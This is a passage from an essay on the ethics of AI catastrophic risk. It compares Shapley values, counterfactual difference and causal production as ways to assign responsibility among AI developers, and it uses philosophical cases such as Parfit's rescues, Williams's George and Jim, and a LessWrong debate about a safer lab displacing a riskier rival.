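*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) extends the point from models to skills, which are packages that add abilities to an AI agent. Checking skills one at a time misses dangers that arise when an agent uses several in sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of skills. With 100 skills, there are about a million sequences of three. Even if the average sequence carries very little risk, the total risk may be substantial. The paper offers this as a rough way to account for risk, and its controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real deployments.

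In practice, it is hard to tell whether an attacker needed every tool they used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, Amazon's analysts found that one attacker had used models from at least two commercial providers and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. If either provider's model alone would have been enough for the simplest attacks, this case is more like the shared flaw than the three products.

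### Averaging over every order

Economists face the same problem when they divide profits. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, consider a group that earns 1 if everybody takes part and nothing otherwise. Each member's departure would cost the group everything, so it can't pay all of them what they add. The solution that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 was to take an average. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, in a random order. Record how much each one adds when it joins, then average that amount over all the possible orders. The result is the party's *Shapley value*:

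Shapley value of party *i* = sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*n* is the number of parties, |*S*| is the number of parties in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the total risk if only the members of *S* build. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of *S*, and nobody else, join before party *i*. The second bracket is the risk that party *i* adds by joining at that point.

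Three developers can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Since the risk appears only once all three products exist, the last to join always adds 9 points and the others add nothing. Developer A is last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (9 + 9) ÷ 6 = 3 points. In the formula, the only group to which A adds anything is the one containing B and C, and the calculation is:

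- weight: 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3
- risk added: 9 − 0 = 9
- Shapley value: 1/3 × 9 = 3

By symmetry, B and C also have 3 points each, and the three values add up to 9.

For the two labs with a 20% chance of a shared flaw, the first to join adds everything and the second adds nothing. Lab A's calculation has two terms:

- if A joins first: 0! × 1! ÷ 2! × (20 − 0) = 1/2 × 20 = 10
- if A joins after B: 1! × 0! ÷ 2! × (20 − 20) = 1/2 × 0 = 0

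Labs A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 10 points, which matches their proportional shares. The Shapley value also works for labs that fail independently. If lab A's stand-alone risk is 10%, lab B's is 20%, and the total is 28%, lab A adds 10 points when it joins first and 8 when it joins second, an average of 9. This average equals lab A's proximate-cause probability when each system was equally likely to strike first.

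For the two language models, by contrast, the Shapley value differs from every other measure. Claude 3 Opus adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, so its developer's share is the average, 20 points. Llama 2 70B adds 3 points if it comes first and 43 if it comes second, so its developer's share is 23 points.

### Why this average?

There are many other ways to divide a total. The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

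- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: two parties that would add the same amount to every group of the others have equal shares.
- *Dummy player*: a party that adds nothing to any group has a share of zero.
- *Additivity*: if the total is the sum of two separate amounts, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

(Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, lists three conditions rather than four, because its version of efficiency includes the one about dummy players.)

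Efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the three developers' shares, since three equal shares of 9 points must be 3 each. The other conditions matter when the parties differ. Suppose developer A's product also has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, in circumstances that do not overlap with the joint risk. Total risk is now 14%. B and C add nothing to the new risk, so A's Shapley value rises by the full 5 points to 8, while B and C stay at 3 each. The proportional share would assign all 14 points to A, because B and C still have no stand-alone risk.

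These conditions are more convincing for money than for moral responsibility. A firm has a fixed profit to pay out, so the payments have to add up to it. Responsibility for a death need not add up to a fixed total, as in the case of the two simultaneous shooters. Symmetry is also questionable, because it depends only on how each party's presence changes the risk. If we count the attacker in the misuse tests as a third party, without whom there is no harm, the attacker and the weak model's developer have about 15 points each, and the strong model's developer has about 13. Most people would assign more responsibility to the attacker than to either developer, because only the attacker is trying to do harm.

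Computer scientists have nonetheless begun to use the Shapley value to allocate responsibility among AI agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If both brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so there is a 12% chance that neither stops and they crash. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash. In that case, Mu and Najib set aside the 12 percentage points that nobody could have prevented and divide the other 88, assigning 64 to the first car and 24 to the second. The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping.

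Mu and Najib use a different baseline from the one above. They imagine that the other car does its best to avoid the crash, rather than that it is absent. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a world in which its rivals still build systems but make them as safe as they can. Mu and Najib hope their approach could contribute to formalising moral responsibility, but they do not claim to have done so.

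### Sempere's case against counterfactuals

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should credit themselves with their Shapley value rather than their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would fail without either of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, but the total good rises from 15 to 20. Two people who each want the largest counterfactual impact could therefore choose P, the worse plan. Their Shapley values are higher for the separate projects, at 10 each compared with 7.5 each for P.

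Sempere also uses cases of overdetermination. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact on its invention, but each has a Shapley value of one half. In an example closer to AI risk, ten people copy OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, since the other nine would have released it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million.

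A later essay, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation, but commenters on the Forum disagreed. One asked what Alice should do if Bob had already sent his money to P. Completing P would produce 15 units and funding Q only 10, but her share of P is 7.5, so she would fund Q if she simply compared shares. The commenter suggested treating decisions that others have already made as part of the environment, and using the Shapley value only among people who are still deciding. Someone replied that large donors rarely have fixed plans, because they adjust their giving to what they expect from one another. AI companies could have the same argument. A company that says its rivals will carry on regardless is treating them as part of the environment, but their plans may be less fixed than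 it claims.

The same difficulty affects Sempere's claim that people who each maximise their Shapley value will also maximise the total. He imagines twenty people who can either work together on a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. Each person's Shapley value is 5 units in the joint project and 10 alone, so by that measure each would do better to work alone. If they all do, the total rises to 200. But if only one person leaves, the joint project fails and the total falls from 100 to 10.

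### Parfit's rescue missions

Parfit had made this kind of objection 35 years earlier. The first of the five mistakes he identifies in moral mathematics is the Share-of-the-Total View, which holds that each member of a group produces an equal part of what the group achieves. He tests this view with two rescue cases.

The first is like the rescue of the hundred miners, where five people stood on the platform and four would have been enough, except that one of the five could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stay, each person's share is 20 lives, which is more than 10, so the view implies that this person should stay, and ten people die needlessly. In the second rescue, there are only four people, all four are needed to save the hundred, and one of them could save fifty others elsewhere. Each person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so the view implies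 that this person should leave, and fifty more people die than if this person had stayed.

Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting from a person's share whatever their participation takes from the others' shares, and adding whatever it contributes to them. In the first rescue, the fifth person's share becomes 20 − 20 = 0. In the second, each person's becomes 25 + 75 = 100. These figures lead to the right choices, but they are no longer shares, because each of the four now counts as saving all hundred people. Parfit accepts this, since in his view each does save a hundred lives with the help of the other three. He concludes that a person should choose by comparing the consequences of each option.

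Both errors have equivalents in AI development. Suppose developer A could either withdraw its product, which would remove the 9% joint risk, or spend the same money on eliminating a separate 5% risk. Its share of the joint risk is only 3 points, so a comparison of shares favours the second option, although that would leave total risk 4 points higher than withdrawing the product. Suppose instead that one of two labs with the shared flaw could either stop, or keep going and eliminate a separate 1% risk. Its share is 10 points, so the comparison favours stopping, even though stopping alone would not reduce the risk from the flaw.

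Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the rescuers' calculation is incomplete. A person who could save fifty people elsewhere brings that ability to every group they join, and the formula should include it. In the second rescue, that person adds 50 in each of the first three of the four positions. In the last position, they add 100 if they stay with the group and 50 if they leave. The average is 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving, which correctly ranks staying higher. In the first rescue, the same method correctly ranks leaving higher, with 28 for leaving and 26 for staying. It also gives Alice 12.5 for completing P, compared with 10 for funding Q.

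This reply succeeds, but it makes the Shapley value redundant as a guide to action. What the smaller groups could have achieved is the same whichever option the person chooses. Only the last position changes, where everyone else has already joined, and its weight is (*n* − 1)! × 0! ÷ *n*! = 1/*n*. Therefore

Difference in Shapley value between two options = difference in the total ÷ *n*

In the second rescue, for example, the difference is (100 − 50) ÷ 4 = 12.5. The option with the higher Shapley value always has the better total, so a board can compare the totals instead.

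Shares may still be a good measure of responsibility, because the two rescues only test whether shares are a good guide to action. If someone gave the four rescuers a reward, it would be sensible to divide it into quarters, even though the miners would have died if any one of the rescuers had been absent. Parfit's remark that each rescuer saves all hundred people suggests an alternative measure, by which each of the three developers creates a 9% risk with the help of the other two.

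Eggleston (2003) argues in *Does Participation Matter* that Parfit is inconsistent about whether it matters morally to take part in something when one's own part makes no difference. Parfit holds that the fifth person on the platform should ignore that they would be taking part in a great rescue, yet he condemns the two simultaneous shooters because they belong to a set that does harm. Petersson can avoid the inconsistency because he does not think that belonging to the set adds anything. Another way to avoid it is to count participation when judging what people have done, but not when they are choosing the best outcome.

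A constraint guides action but doesn't tell developers to choose the option with the lowest total risk. It therefore does not fit neatly into either of those uses, and the rescues do not rule out a constraint based on shares. Whether such a constraint would work depends on how the shares change with the number of developers.

### More developers, smaller shares

The Shapley value can handle the three products, for which the proportional share gives no result, but it also shrinks as more labs adopt a flawed method. Suppose five labs share a flaw that creates a 20% risk. The first lab to join adds all 20 points, and each lab is first in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 points. All five again comply with a 5% limit while total risk stays at 20%.

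This dilution follows from efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the total. Under that requirement, a limit of 5% per lab allows a total of up to 25% with five labs and 50% with ten. A regulator could instead set a maximum for the total and divide it by the number of labs. With a maximum of 5%, four labs could have 1.25 percentage points each, but five labs could have only 1 each. An existing lab could then break the rule merely because another company entered the market. That might be a reasonable way to ration risk, but it is not much like a rule against endangering other people.

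Sempere finds a similar effect when he divides credit. If saving a life takes four indispensable parties, one of them a donor who gives $5,000, the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life. With a hundred such parties, it is a hundredth. He considers this a problem for comparing charities, because the number of parties varies between fields.

Companies can also change the number of parties without changing what they build. If one company sold all three of the jointly dangerous products, its Shapley value would be 9 points, above a 5% limit. If three companies sold one product each, each company's value would be 3 points and all three would comply.

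A split also changes the figures of companies that weren't involved in it. Suppose developer A divides itself into two subsidiaries. Each might supply an essential half of A's product, or each might sell the full product, so that either would be enough. The table shows the Shapley values in percentage points.

| Structure of developer A | A's owner in total | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 3 | 3 | 3 |
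| Two subsidiaries, both essential | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two subsidiaries, either one enough | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In the second row, four essential parties each get a quarter of the 9 points. In the third, a subsidiary makes a difference only if it joins after B and C but before the other subsidiary. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each subsidiary gets 2/24 × 9 = 0.75 points, and B and C divide the remaining 7.5. A's owner can therefore halve its total by duplicating its product, which makes B and C appear more dangerous. Duplication has the opposite effect in the case of the shared flaw. If lab A splits into two labs that both use the flawed method, its owner's total rises from 10 to 13.3 points, and lab B's falls from 10 to 6.7.

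Splitting can also reduce counterfactual difference to zero, as with the company that divided its researchers between two subsidiaries. In the third row of the table, A's split leaves each of its subsidiaries with a difference of zero. B and C have a difference of 9 points in all three rows, so A's reorganisation does not affect their figures.

These changes can be large in realistic examples. Sempere describes a charity whose reminders to use a government's vaccination programme lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them essential.

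Treating everything under common ownership as one party would solve the problem for subsidiaries, but not for a company that sells off a division, or for suppliers and customers whose contributions are also essential. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to attribute the risk of an extreme event to each agent's individual actions. Dividing the risk among actions instead of companies has the same problem, because a company's total would depend on whether training and releasing a model counted as one action or two, and none of the four conditions settles that.

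## A safer lab that displaces a more dangerous rival

A lab may lower total risk by building a dangerous system if that system takes the place of a worse one. One defence of Anthropic relies on this possibility. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, argued that ordinary professional ethics forbids people to keep releasing cutting-edge AI when their own colleagues, including the chief executive, see a double-digit chance that it will cause human extinction. A commenter replied in Anthropic's defence that someone at the company might think the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and 30% if another company does. That person might reasonably doubt that Anthropic should stop.

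In the simplest version of the example, only one company builds the decisive system. The safer lab is certain to build it if it tries, and a rival builds it if the lab stays out.

- total risk if the safer lab builds: 15%
- total risk if it stays out: 30%
- counterfactual difference: 15 − 30 = −15 points
- proximate-cause probability: 15 points

The lab's decision to build makes the world safer, but if a catastrophe does happen, the lab's own system will have caused it.

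More realistically, the safer lab might lose the race. Say each lab wins half the time and the loser then gives up.

- total risk: 1/2 × 15 + 1/2 × 30 = 22.5%
- counterfactual difference: 22.5 − 30 = −7.5 points
- proximate-cause probability: 1/2 × 15 = 7.5 points
- Shapley value: the lab adds 15 points if it joins first and 22.5 − 30 = −7.5 if it joins second, so the average is (15 − 7.5) ÷ 2 = 3.75 points

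The table gives the figures for both labs, in percentage points.

| Measure | Safer lab, certain to win | Its rival | Safer lab, even race | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | −15 | 0 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Proximate-cause probability | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Proportional share | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 15 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| Stand-alone risk | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |

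Strangely, the Shapley value in this case assigns the safer lab more risk the less likely that lab is to do any damage. When the safer lab is certain to win, its value is zero, and the measure assigns all 15 points to the rival, even though the rival never builds anything. If the safer lab were certain to lose, it would add 15 points by joining first and nothing by joining second, so its value would be 7.5 points, even though its system would never run.

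These figures all assume that the losing company never builds AGI. Another commenter objected that other companies would by default still create AGI after Anthropic had done so. If both systems run and their failures are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 85% × 70% = 59.5%, so total risk is 40.5%. The safer lab's counterfactual difference is then +10.5 points, compared with 30% from the rival alone. With these numbers, the lab lowers total risk only if its chance of preventing the rival from building AGI is above about 41%. The first commenter agreed that the net effect was not just the difference between 15% and 30%, but said the hope was that the first company to build AGI would influence how people first use it and what regulations they write.

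### Killing Bob and operating on a patient

The longest argument under Samin's post was between Ben and Neel. Neel judges actions by their consequences, especially when the stakes are this high, so he favours whatever makes extinction less likely. Ben thinks it is wrong to race to build something that could kill everyone, even if racing would make extinction less likely. He also cares about consequences in the end, but he thinks people predict them badly and do better by keeping to fixed rules. He gives the example of an assassin who is about to kill two people and offers to spare one if someone else kills the other. Ben says anyone who accepted the offer should still face prosecution for murder.

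Neel objected that a murder victim would normally have lived if the murderer had done nothing, whereas if Anthropic did nothing, somebody else might build AGI and everyone might die anyway. Ben said this doesn't matter, because other people's plans to murder Bob don't permit anyone else to murder him, even by a method slightly less likely to work. Neel thought the word "murder" confused the issue, since Anthropic would not cause extinction on purpose. He compared the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The operation adds a new way for the patient to die but makes death less likely overall. Ben answered that a surgeon may not do this without consent, and that if the patient died, the family could take the surgeon to court.

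Neel then pointed out that ordinary morality already makes exceptions to its rules, for example when people consent to a risk or when others force an innocent person to do something terrible. He proposed another exception for cases where a bad outcome may well happen anyway. Someone may then take an action that adds some risk if they believe, even after allowing for their own bias and overconfidence, that they can make the outcome less likely. He would still call a company highly reckless if it were the only one able to cause extinction, because it could eliminate the risk by stopping.

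Ben also allowed that a company might be in merely "murky" moral territory if it loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine, asked them to shut down its whole industry, and lobbied seriously for that. Neel took this to mean that he and Ben agreed in principle and differed only over how good the reasons had to be. Another commenter, Ryan, suggested that Ben's condition was more like asking for consent.

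Both analogies can have the same numbers as the two labs. Suppose Bob's enemies have a 30% chance of killing him, but will go home if someone else makes an attempt that has a 15% chance of killing him. Or suppose the patient's illness has a 30% chance of being fatal, and the operation that cures it has a 15% chance of being fatal. In each case the counterfactual difference is −15 percentage points and the proximate-cause probability is 15%. Most people would condemn the new assassin but let the surgeon operate if the patient agreed. Neither measure can explain this difference in judgment, because each gives the same figure in both cases.

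Part of the explanation is intention. The assassin is trying to kill Bob, whereas the surgeon is trying to save the patient, and AI companies are more like the surgeon here. But the murder case remains partly relevant even without an intention to kill. In another hypothetical case, a man is about to fire a revolver at a sleeping stranger for the thrill of it, with bullets in two of the six chambers. He will leave if a bystander takes his turn, and the bystander would load only one bullet, which would cut the stranger's risk from about 33% to 17%. Taking the turn may be defensible if the bystander has no other way to stop the man, but it clearly isn't if the bystander could wake the stranger or call the police. It looks even worse if the bystander makes money from each shot.

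The need for consent supports Ben's view. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would improve their chances, and a surgeon who went ahead would wrong them. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can't ask, but AI companies can at least ask the public and governments. Ryan's idea that a loud warning resembles a request for consent seems only partly right, since a surgeon who announces an operation and hears no objection still doesn't have permission. Neel also had a practical worry that governments often don't do what informed citizens would want.

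The surgery analogy also depends on one person bearing both the old risk and the new one. That is roughly true of extinction, which would kill everyone whichever company caused it, but it need not be true of smaller catastrophes. Suppose the rival's system would endanger only one city, with a 30% chance of disaster, and the safer lab's system would endanger only another, with a 15% chance. The lab's counterfactual difference is still −15 points, but people in the second city now face a risk they would otherwise have escaped and, unlike the patient, get no reduction in another risk in return.

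Finally, a rival company, unlike an illness, can change its plans. A surgeon has no excuse for operating when a safer treatment would cure the patient. A safer lab therefore needs to show that it couldn't have stopped the rival by less dangerous means, such as supporting a law that would bind them both.

### Two ways of causing something

Ben and Neel also seem to disagree about what it takes to cause a catastrophe. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that people use the word "cause" for two different relations. One is *dependence*, where one event would not have happened without another. The other is *production*, where one event helps bring about another. Usually an event depends on whatever produced it, so the difference goes unnoticed.

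When the two children throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock produces the shattering, although Billy's would have shattered the bottle anyway. Hall gives a version, which he credits to Steve Yablo, in which Billy's rock contains a computer. If Suzy's throw had been different in any way, Billy's rock would have changed course and broken the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw makes no difference even to the details, but it still breaks the bottle. Similarly, a lab whose system kills everyone produces their deaths even if a rival's system was ready to kill them in the same second.

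Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying to bomb a target when Billy, a pilot hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from his plane to hers. Similarly, if an AI company persuaded a government to abolish safety inspections, a catastrophe at another lab might depend on that lobbying even though the company's own systems had no part in it.

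Counterfactual difference measures dependence in terms of probability. Proximate-cause probability measures something close to production, but production is broader and, like the NESS test, may also count a lab's suppliers as causes. Hall's distinction between dependence and production doesn't settle which one morality should care about. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that no existing account fully analyzes causation, though some identify several useful concepts.

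Hall thinks that dependence is what matters for decisions. He imagines a bad player who wants only for the team to win. The team is certain to win if the player sits out and will probably lose otherwise. Playing would give the player a chance to help produce a victory, but that is no reason to play. Similarly, a board that wants only to prevent extinction should look at the counterfactual difference its decision makes.

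But Hall adds that an agent may also care about who causes an outcome. If something awful will happen whatever a person does, it may still matter to them whether it happens partly through their own behaviour. In that case, they should consider how their involvement depends on their choice. For the safer lab that is certain to win, the chance that its system causes a catastrophe is 15% if it builds and zero if it doesn't. Building therefore raises the lab's own chance of causing a catastrophe by 15 percentage points, although it lowers the total risk by 15 points. An agent-relative constraint gives each lab a reason to consider the change in its own chance.

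### Preemption and harm

Theories of harm have the same difficulty. Parfit's view that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off is a form of the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm* as a test of overall harm. This account has trouble with *preemption*, in which one harmful event prevents another that would have been as bad or worse. In a standard example, Knight chokes Phil but would otherwise have dismembered him. The account seems to imply that the choking did Phil no harm. It also implies that the safer lab's system harms nobody if it kills people whom the rival's system would have killed at the same time.

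The word "overall" makes this a little easier to accept. A surgeon's cut is harmful in one respect but not overall, and a defender of the account could say the same of the choking. Daniel Immerman instead proposes comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This gives the right answer about Knight, but Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the proposal has fatal problems when someone does several things at once. It also seems unlikely to help with the labs, because the greater danger comes from the rival, which will build if the safer lab does nothing.

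A causal account of harming avoids the problem because it does not compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares a person's condition with their earlier condition. On this view, if the safer lab's system kills people, it harms them because they were alive before the attack and are dead afterwards. The argument assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. Otherwise, the rival's readiness to build could still be a reason to deny that the lab's system caused the deaths.

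Many philosophers still prefer counterfactual accounts. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes a paper by Adam Wingårdh, which calls such accounts dominant and says that objections from special cases have limited force. But preemption is less of a special case for AI companies than for people like Phil, because each company usually has rivals trying to build similar systems. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* suggests revising the standard account so that only alternatives relevant to a particular question count. Ben and Neel may have been disagreeing about which alternatives are relevant. Neel treats someone else building AGI as the relevant alternative, while Ben considers a competitor's plan to do something wrong no more relevant than the other plots against Bob.

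### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist with young children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously. If George accepts, he will help to make weapons, but there will probably be fewer of them, or they will arrive later. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much overall well-being they produce, would tell him to take the job. Williams disagrees. He thinks each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, and that utilitarians attack George's integrity when they ask him to set aside his deepest commitments because of what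 another chemist would do.

George's case resembles that of a safety-minded engineer offered a job at an AI company, but it is a weak basis for a constraint against imposing risk. Williams's argument concerns what the job would do to George. It gives a chemist who has never minded weapons research no obvious reason to refuse, although the weapons would be just as dangerous. A constraint against imposing risk also has to protect potential victims from people without scruples.

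In Williams's second example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. The captives beg him to accept. Williams supposes that Jim should do it, though he denies that this is obvious. Jim would cause a death, but the number of deaths would fall from twenty to one, and the man he shot would have died anyway. George would also lower the total danger by doing something he abhors. But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, and the people at risk are asking him to go ahead. George, by contrast, has only his colleague's prediction of what another chemist would do, and nobody has asked the weapons' future victims.

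### What the constraint should follow

A constraint must sometimes forbid an act that would lead to a better outcome. A rule based on counterfactual difference could do this in some cases. With a 5% limit, for example, it could forbid a lab to add 6 percentage points of risk to cure cancer. But it could never forbid a lab to create a danger that displaced a greater one. It would also let people accept the assassin's offer in Ben's example, which agent-relative constraints are supposed to forbid. So if there is an agent-relative constraint against imposing catastrophic risk, it has to use production, or something like it, at least to identify which risks belong to a lab.

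Many people's reactions seem to fit this. Under Samin's post, one commenter doubted that the public would accept the defense that other companies were already endangering everyone, so Anthropic's "relative contribution to the omnicide was low". The commenter expected people to think that nobody may risk extinction at all, and to riot worldwide if they understood the stakes. Another commenter asked why nobody had rioted against the creators of nuclear weapons. That is a fair challenge to the prediction of riots, though people can object to something without rioting.

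Production can't be enough to violate the constraint, however, because then surgeons would violate it whenever they performed a sufficiently dangerous operation. One solution is that the constraint protects the patient, who can waive it. Neel's examples from the COVID-19 pandemic are harder to explain this way. He thought that the widespread use of vaccines and antiviral drugs was clearly worthwhile, even though it may have made resistant strains more likely to spread, which would have endangered people who never agreed to it. He expected the reply that elected governments had authorised these measures, and pointed out that vaccine manufacturers, whom nobody elected, also took part. But the manufacturers were acting within a public programme, whereas a company that decides for itself that the world needs a safer competitor has no comparable authority.

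### People whose risk falls

Neel's side has a powerful argument that doesn't depend on any general theory of ethics. If the safer lab is certain to replace the rival, each of the world's eight billion people has a 15% chance of dying in the catastrophe instead of 30%, and expected deaths fall from 2.4 billion to 1.2 billion. Nobody's risk rises, so it is hard to see who could complain. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether it makes any difference to be killed by OpenAI's AI rather than Anthropic's. The question was a criticism of Anthropic, but it also counts against a constraint based on production, because the victims have much more reason to care how likely they are to be killed than whose system kills them. If the lab stays out to avoid being the killer, expected deaths are 1.2 billion higher than if it had entered.

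One reply is that a lower risk may still kill people who would otherwise have lived. If the two systems' flaws are independent, there are four possibilities:

- only the safer lab's system would be fatal: 15% × 70% = 10.5%
- only the rival's would be fatal: 85% × 30% = 25.5%
- both would be fatal: 15% × 30% = 4.5%
- neither would be fatal: 85% × 70% = 59.5%

By displacing the rival, the safer lab has a 25.5% chance of saving everyone and a 10.5% chance of killing everyone although the rival's system would have been safe. The difference is the same 15-point reduction in risk as before. In the bad case, the victims would have a complaint even under the counterfactual comparative account, although they could not have known this in advance. The reply fails if the systems share their flaws, because if the safer lab's system is fatal only when the rival's would have been, it never kills anyone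 who would have survived without it.

A better reply, suggested by the refusing patient, is that a lower risk gives people a reason to agree but isn't the same as their agreement. Still, one patient's refusal mainly affects that patient, whereas a refusal by some of the world's population would leave everyone else with the 30% risk. Giving each person a veto would therefore be unfair to those who want the safer lab to build. A collective decision, such as the democratic consent Häggström asks for, seems the most that people could demand.

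People could also complain that the lab compared itself with the wrong alternative. If it could have cut its own risk from 15% to 5% by spending more on testing, and still have displaced the rival, it exposed everyone to 10 percentage points of needless risk. The fact that the rival would have been more dangerous doesn't justify that extra risk.

It would be a mistake to leave the rival out of the comparison just because building its system would be wrong. Without the rival, the alternative to the safer lab would be a world in which nobody builds, and the lab's counterfactual difference would be 15 − 0 = +15 points, the same as its proximate-cause probability. Suppose a bodyguard pushes Bob out of a gunman's line of fire, and the push has a 15% chance of causing a fatal fall. If we left out the gunman, the bodyguard would seem only to have endangered Bob. Courts face a similar choice when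 they imagine what would have happened without a defendant's breach of duty. Steel and Williams (2025), in *Constructing the No Breach Counterfactual*, say that the law clearly does not exclude all wrongdoing from that imagined world, but that the exact limits of the current rule are uncertain.

The argument that nobody can complain about the safer lab is strongest when the lab is very likely to keep the rival out, has made its own system as safe as it can, and has no safer way to stop the rival. Such a lab may still violate a strict constraint on the risk it produces itself, but its critics would have to explain whom the constraint protects.

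### Rules that other people already break

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander asks when other people's behaviour releases someone from a rule, rather than who causes the harm. He begins with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. He argues that even someone who correctly foresees that an assassination would do good should refrain, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and everyone is safer if nobody acts on such forecasts.

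Alexander then looks for a general principle. One candidate is to act only in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. This explains the rule against assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. Another is never to be the first to break a working norm. Ukraine could then keep its army, since other countries already have armies, but Alexander could also spread well-meant misinformation on his blog, because plenty of people already do that. He settles on a principle that forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, except when the norm has failed in such a way that a person who kept to it would be cooperating while an enemy took advantage. The exception covers Ukraine's army but not misinformation on his blog, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and doesn't doom him to lose.

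In Alexander's example of the 80% and 90% companies, if supporting the first is certain to replace the second's system with its own, total risk falls by 10 percentage points, but the supporter helps to create an 80% risk. Alexander permits the support because the norm against it has collapsed and because he sees no other group that is holding back and would suffer if the supporters defected. He also permits mass politics by the other side in the dispute, the campaigners who want to pause or ban AI research. Some people worry that it would lead them into vapid slogans and unsavoury alliances, but the norm against such methods is, if anything, even weaker.

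Alexander's concession about the camp guard may be unnecessary, because his final principle doesn't clearly permit the job. Someone who refuses to be a guard isn't at war with the other guards and doesn't lose to them by refusing, just as Alexander doesn't lose to dishonest bloggers by being honest. If the principle forbids the job for that reason, it may also forbid supporting the 80% company, unless those who hold back are in something like Ukraine's position. His verdict on AI companies seems to rest on the earlier, looser version of the principle, which requires only that others have already broken the norm. That version has the same weakness as dividing risk into shares, because the constraint becomes easier to satisfy as more people do the dangerous thing.

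*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply by TFD, argues that Alexander leaves out what the supporter thinks. TFD thinks supporting a company can violate a constraint only if the supporter believes the company is fairly likely to cause great harm, even if the company really is dangerous. This seems right about blame, but as a limit on what people may do, it favors those who don't think about the risk. An engineer who has carefully estimated the risk at 15% could be violating the constraint, while a colleague who has never thought about it could not. It would be better to ask what each of them should believe, given the evidence.

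A lab may enter the race because it thinks it is safer than its rival, while the rival thinks the same about itself. If each believes its own system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's has a 30% chance, each calculates a counterfactual difference of −15 points for itself and has a reason to beat the other. At most one of them can be right. If the true figure is 30% for both, total risk stays at 30% whichever lab wins, so neither reduces it by displacing the other.

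## Anthropic's presence in the race

The safer lab's figures so far are based on the assumption that the rival's system would be equally dangerous with or without a competitor. But Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If so, a company that enters the race can make its rivals' systems more dangerous and may raise total risk even if its own system is the safest.

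Take the even race again, with a 15% risk from the safer lab's system and a 30% risk from the rival's if the rival builds alone. Let *r* be the risk from the rival's system once the rival has a competitor:

Total risk if the safer lab enters = 1/2 × 15% + 1/2 × *r*

If the rival doesn't hurry, *r* stays at 30% and total risk is 22.5%, as before. If *r* rises to 45%, total risk is 30%, the same as if the safer lab had stayed out. Above 45%, the lab's entry increases total risk. The table shows the entrant's figures, in percentage points, for three values of *r*.

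| | *r* = 30% | *r* = 45% | *r* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
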